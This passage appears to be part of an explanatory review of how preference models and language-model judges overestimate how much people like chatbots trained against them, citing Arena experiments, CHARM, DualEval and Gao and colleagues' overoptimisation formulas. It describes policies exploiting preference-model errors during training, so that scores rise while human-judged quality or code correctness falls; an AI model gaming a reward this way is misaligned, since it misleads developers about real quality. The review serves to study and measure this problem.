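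| Preference model used in training | Arena score | Win rate against starting chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 55% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 54% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 54% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 53% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 | 52% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 49% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 49% |
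| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 49% |

Each score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. By that standard, people clearly preferred four of the nine trained chatbots to the chatbot they were trained from. Frick and colleagues do not report how much improvement the preference models predicted for each chatbot. But if training raised the preference models' scores as intended, any large lead they predicted for the bottom four was an overestimate. One of those four was trained with a Skywork model closely related to the one that overrated the SimPO chatbot.

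### Which tests predict success with people

Frick and colleagues also checked which tests of a preference model best predicted the votes on the chatbot trained with it. The best predictor was simple accuracy, which is how often the preference model picked the same response as a person had in 16,038 earlier comparisons.

Frick and colleagues had each preference model rank 20 well-known chatbots and compared its ranking with the human one. How closely the two rankings agreed had almost no correlation with the later votes. A preference model can therefore reproduce a leaderboard well and still be a poor guide to training. This may be because small errors cancel out over thousands of prompts, while a policy learns to exploit them on individual prompts.

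RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes, but Frick and colleagues had chosen preference models that did well on RewardBench, so there was little variation in the scores to learn from. A preference model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 when the measure was accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

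These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine preference models. The reported overall correlation is 0.77, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. All nine chatbots were also trained from the same starting model with the same method, DPO. DPO learns from responses the starting model had already written, so the chatbot has fewer chances to encounter the preference model's errors than it would under reinforcement learning.

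### Rankings of newer chatbots

The evidence on newer chatbots is about rankings. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two preference models to score responses from 18 chatbots, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One preference model belongs to Arena, the company behind the voting website, and was trained on over five million human comparisons. The other, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, is smaller and public. The table shows how closely ranking the chatbots by average score matched Arena's public leaderboards, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

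| Requests | Arena's preference model | Public preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Other specialist topics | 0.87 | 0.22 |

The public model was therefore a poor guide to which of these chatbots people prefer. Arena's own model may have had an advantage, because the comparisons it was trained on probably overlap with the votes behind the leaderboards. On everyday requests, the two preference models' rankings correlated only weakly (0.25) after Li and colleagues fitted their statistical model to the scores.

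These correlations don't show whether the predicted leads were too large, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Li and colleagues also divide the scores by their standard deviation before converting them into preference probabilities. If the standard deviation were 3, a lead of 3 units would become a lead of 1, and the predicted win rate would drop from 95% to 73%. They report that their fitted probabilities are well calibrated, but for the Arena-style requests they check them against these rescaled predictions, not human votes.

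### Language models as judges

Some developers use a language model as a judge to choose between two responses, instead of using a preference model's scores. These judges can also overestimate how much people like a chatbot. *CHARM* had six judges compare the SimPO chatbot with DeepSeek-V3 on 1,000 prompts. The reported mismatches imply that people would choose the SimPO chatbot about 29% of the time.

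| Judge | Share of picks for the SimPO chatbot |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% |

The last two judges chose the SimPO chatbot less often than people would, but this needn't be an error. Counting only a judge's picks can push a win rate away from 50%, as in Bai and colleagues' ranking curve. A human win rate of 29% could therefore become 21% even if the judge's estimates of people's preferences were perfect.

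In AlpacaEval, a language-model judge compares each chatbot with an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. *CHARM* lists the resulting win rates for 23 chatbots beside their Arena ratings. The judge's win rate is higher than the one implied by the Arena ratings for only three chatbots, including the SimPO chatbot, which has 72% from the judge and 45% from the Arena ratings. The judge's win rate is lower for the other 20, often by about 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B wins 21% of the time according to the judge and 40% according to the Arena ratings.

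Most of these chatbots have a lower Arena rating than GPT-4 Turbo, so a judge that underestimates their win rates overestimates GPT-4 Turbo's lead. The judge may favour GPT-4 Turbo because both are versions of GPT-4. Arena ratings also count a tie as half a win for each side, which keeps the human win rates closer to 50%.

Ties alone can create an apparent gap. Suppose a judge gives a new chatbot 60% wins, 12% losses and 28% ties, while people give it 50% wins, 10% losses and 40% ties. The judge seems to overestimate the chatbot by 10 percentage points, but the difference arises because people declared more ties. When ties are excluded, the chatbot wins 83% of the time with both.

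Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had language models and three ordinary people compare chatbots' responses without knowing which chatbot wrote them. They describe the comparison as a small check on their other results, so it can't give a precise estimate of the gap. The judges were also general-purpose language models, and their errors don't show how large a preference model's error is.

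### A preference model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a large preference model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. It compared pairs of responses from a policy, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the large model.

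They set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured quality in standard deviations of the large model's scores. One unit in their results is therefore not 174 Elo points. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the formulas that best fitted the large model's scores were

best-of-n: quality = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on both the preference model and the method. α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement.

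Both formulas predict that quality rises to a peak and then falls. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α / (2β), and quality returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and quality returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement-learning formula breaks down very close to the start, where it implies infinitely fast improvement.

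The table uses invented coefficients for best-of-n, α = 0.8 and β = 0.16. It assumes the smaller preference model's score rises by 1 for each unit of d.

| Responses drawn | d | Predicted quality | Quality by the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.92 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

In this example, the prediction with 64 responses is almost twice as high as it should be, even though more optimisation would still improve the responses. The overestimate can therefore be large well before optimisation starts to make responses worse.

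Under the same assumption, the difference between the predicted slope of 1 and α contributes 0.5 to the overestimate at the peak, and the β term contributes 1.0. Gao and colleagues associate the first part with the selection effect and most of the second with responses unlike those in the training data. The straight line only roughly describes the preference model's scores, and they found no formula that fitted those scores well.

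They chose their best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 responses, and its predictions held when they checked it on up to 60,000.

### What made the artificial gap smaller

Gao and colleagues found that larger preference models produced better policies and withstood more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted preference models of every size, and only β changed with size. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even the largest preference models did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the policy, but going through the same data four times didn't.

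The size of the policy mattered less, though only two sizes were tested. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. But the difference between the two preference models' scores was almost the same for both policies, and quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty raised the smaller preference model's score at a given KL divergence but did not improve quality, so the overestimate grew. The penalty affected quality much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

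Gao and colleagues' estimate for fresh data follows from the reinforcement-learning formula. If a developer divides a distance d into k equal rounds, every round covers d/k, and adding up the rounds gives

k × (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β × ln d) + β × d × ln k

The gain from the extra rounds is therefore β × d × ln k. With invented values of α = 0.6, β = 0.2 and d = 10, one round raises quality by 1.4 and five rounds raise it by 4.6, more than three times as much. An increase that large is probably far too optimistic, because the gains soon levelled off in Wolf and colleagues' simulation.

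Using a large preference model in place of people probably makes the gap look smaller than it would be with human judges, because the large and small models may share errors and the large model's choices contained no noise. Gao and colleagues saw similar patterns in a second set of tasks but leave open whether the results apply to human judges.

### Answers that a program can check

Programs can check some answers without relying on another preference model. Frick and colleagues collected 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. They had preference models choose the best from samples of up to 32 responses, then checked whether the chosen response was correct. On programming problems, many preference models chose correct answers less often once the number of responses grew large. The average top score can only rise as more responses are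 drawn, so these models' scores went up even as their choices became less accurate.

Weng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter policy against a recent Skywork preference model. The policy's score on a writing test judged by a language model rose from 50.4 to 58.7. Its pass rate fell from 57.1% to 56.1% on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit. A reward that included automatic checks of such instructions raised the pass rate to 69.2%.

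Neither study measured how much people liked the results. People may prefer a well-written response that misses a word limit, so a failed check doesn't always mean that the preference model overestimated how much people like the response.

### The measurements side by side

The table lists human baselines first. The percentages are win rates for the first chatbot named. Most of those from *CHARM* are converted from its mismatch figures or Arena ratings.

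| Study | Yardstick | Strength of optimisation | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers' picks in live conversations | Reinforcement learning, KL divergence typically below 100 | Higher Elo scores | Significantly lower Elo scores, no figures |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters' choices between policy and human-written summaries | Reinforcement learning, KL divergence up to 250 | Preference rises with the score | Preference rises, then falls |
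| *CHARM*, Skywork model | Arena ratings, SimPO chatbot against GPT-4o-mini | Extra preference tuning | 79% | 42% |
| *CHARM*, same model after correction | Arena ratings, same pair | Extra preference tuning | 40% or 44% | 42% |
| *CHARM*, Skywork model | Arena ratings, Llama-3.1-8B against GPT-4o-mini | Developer's standard training | 34% or 39% | 37% |
| *CHARM*, AlpacaEval's language-model judge | Arena ratings, SimPO chatbot against GPT-4 Turbo | Extra preference tuning | 72% | 45% |
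| *CHARM*, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Arena ratings, SimPO chatbot against DeepSeek-V3 | Extra preference tuning | 21% | 29% |
| Frick and colleagues | Fresh Arena votes, trained chatbots against their starting model | DPO on the best of 16 responses | Not reported | 49% to 55% |
| Gao and colleagues | Preference model with 6 billion parameters | Best-of-n with up to 60,000 responses, and reinforcement learning | Quality keeps rising | Quality rises, then falls |
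| Frick and colleagues | Automatic checks of programming answers | Best-of-n with up to 32 responses | Top score keeps rising | For many preference models, correctness rises, then falls |
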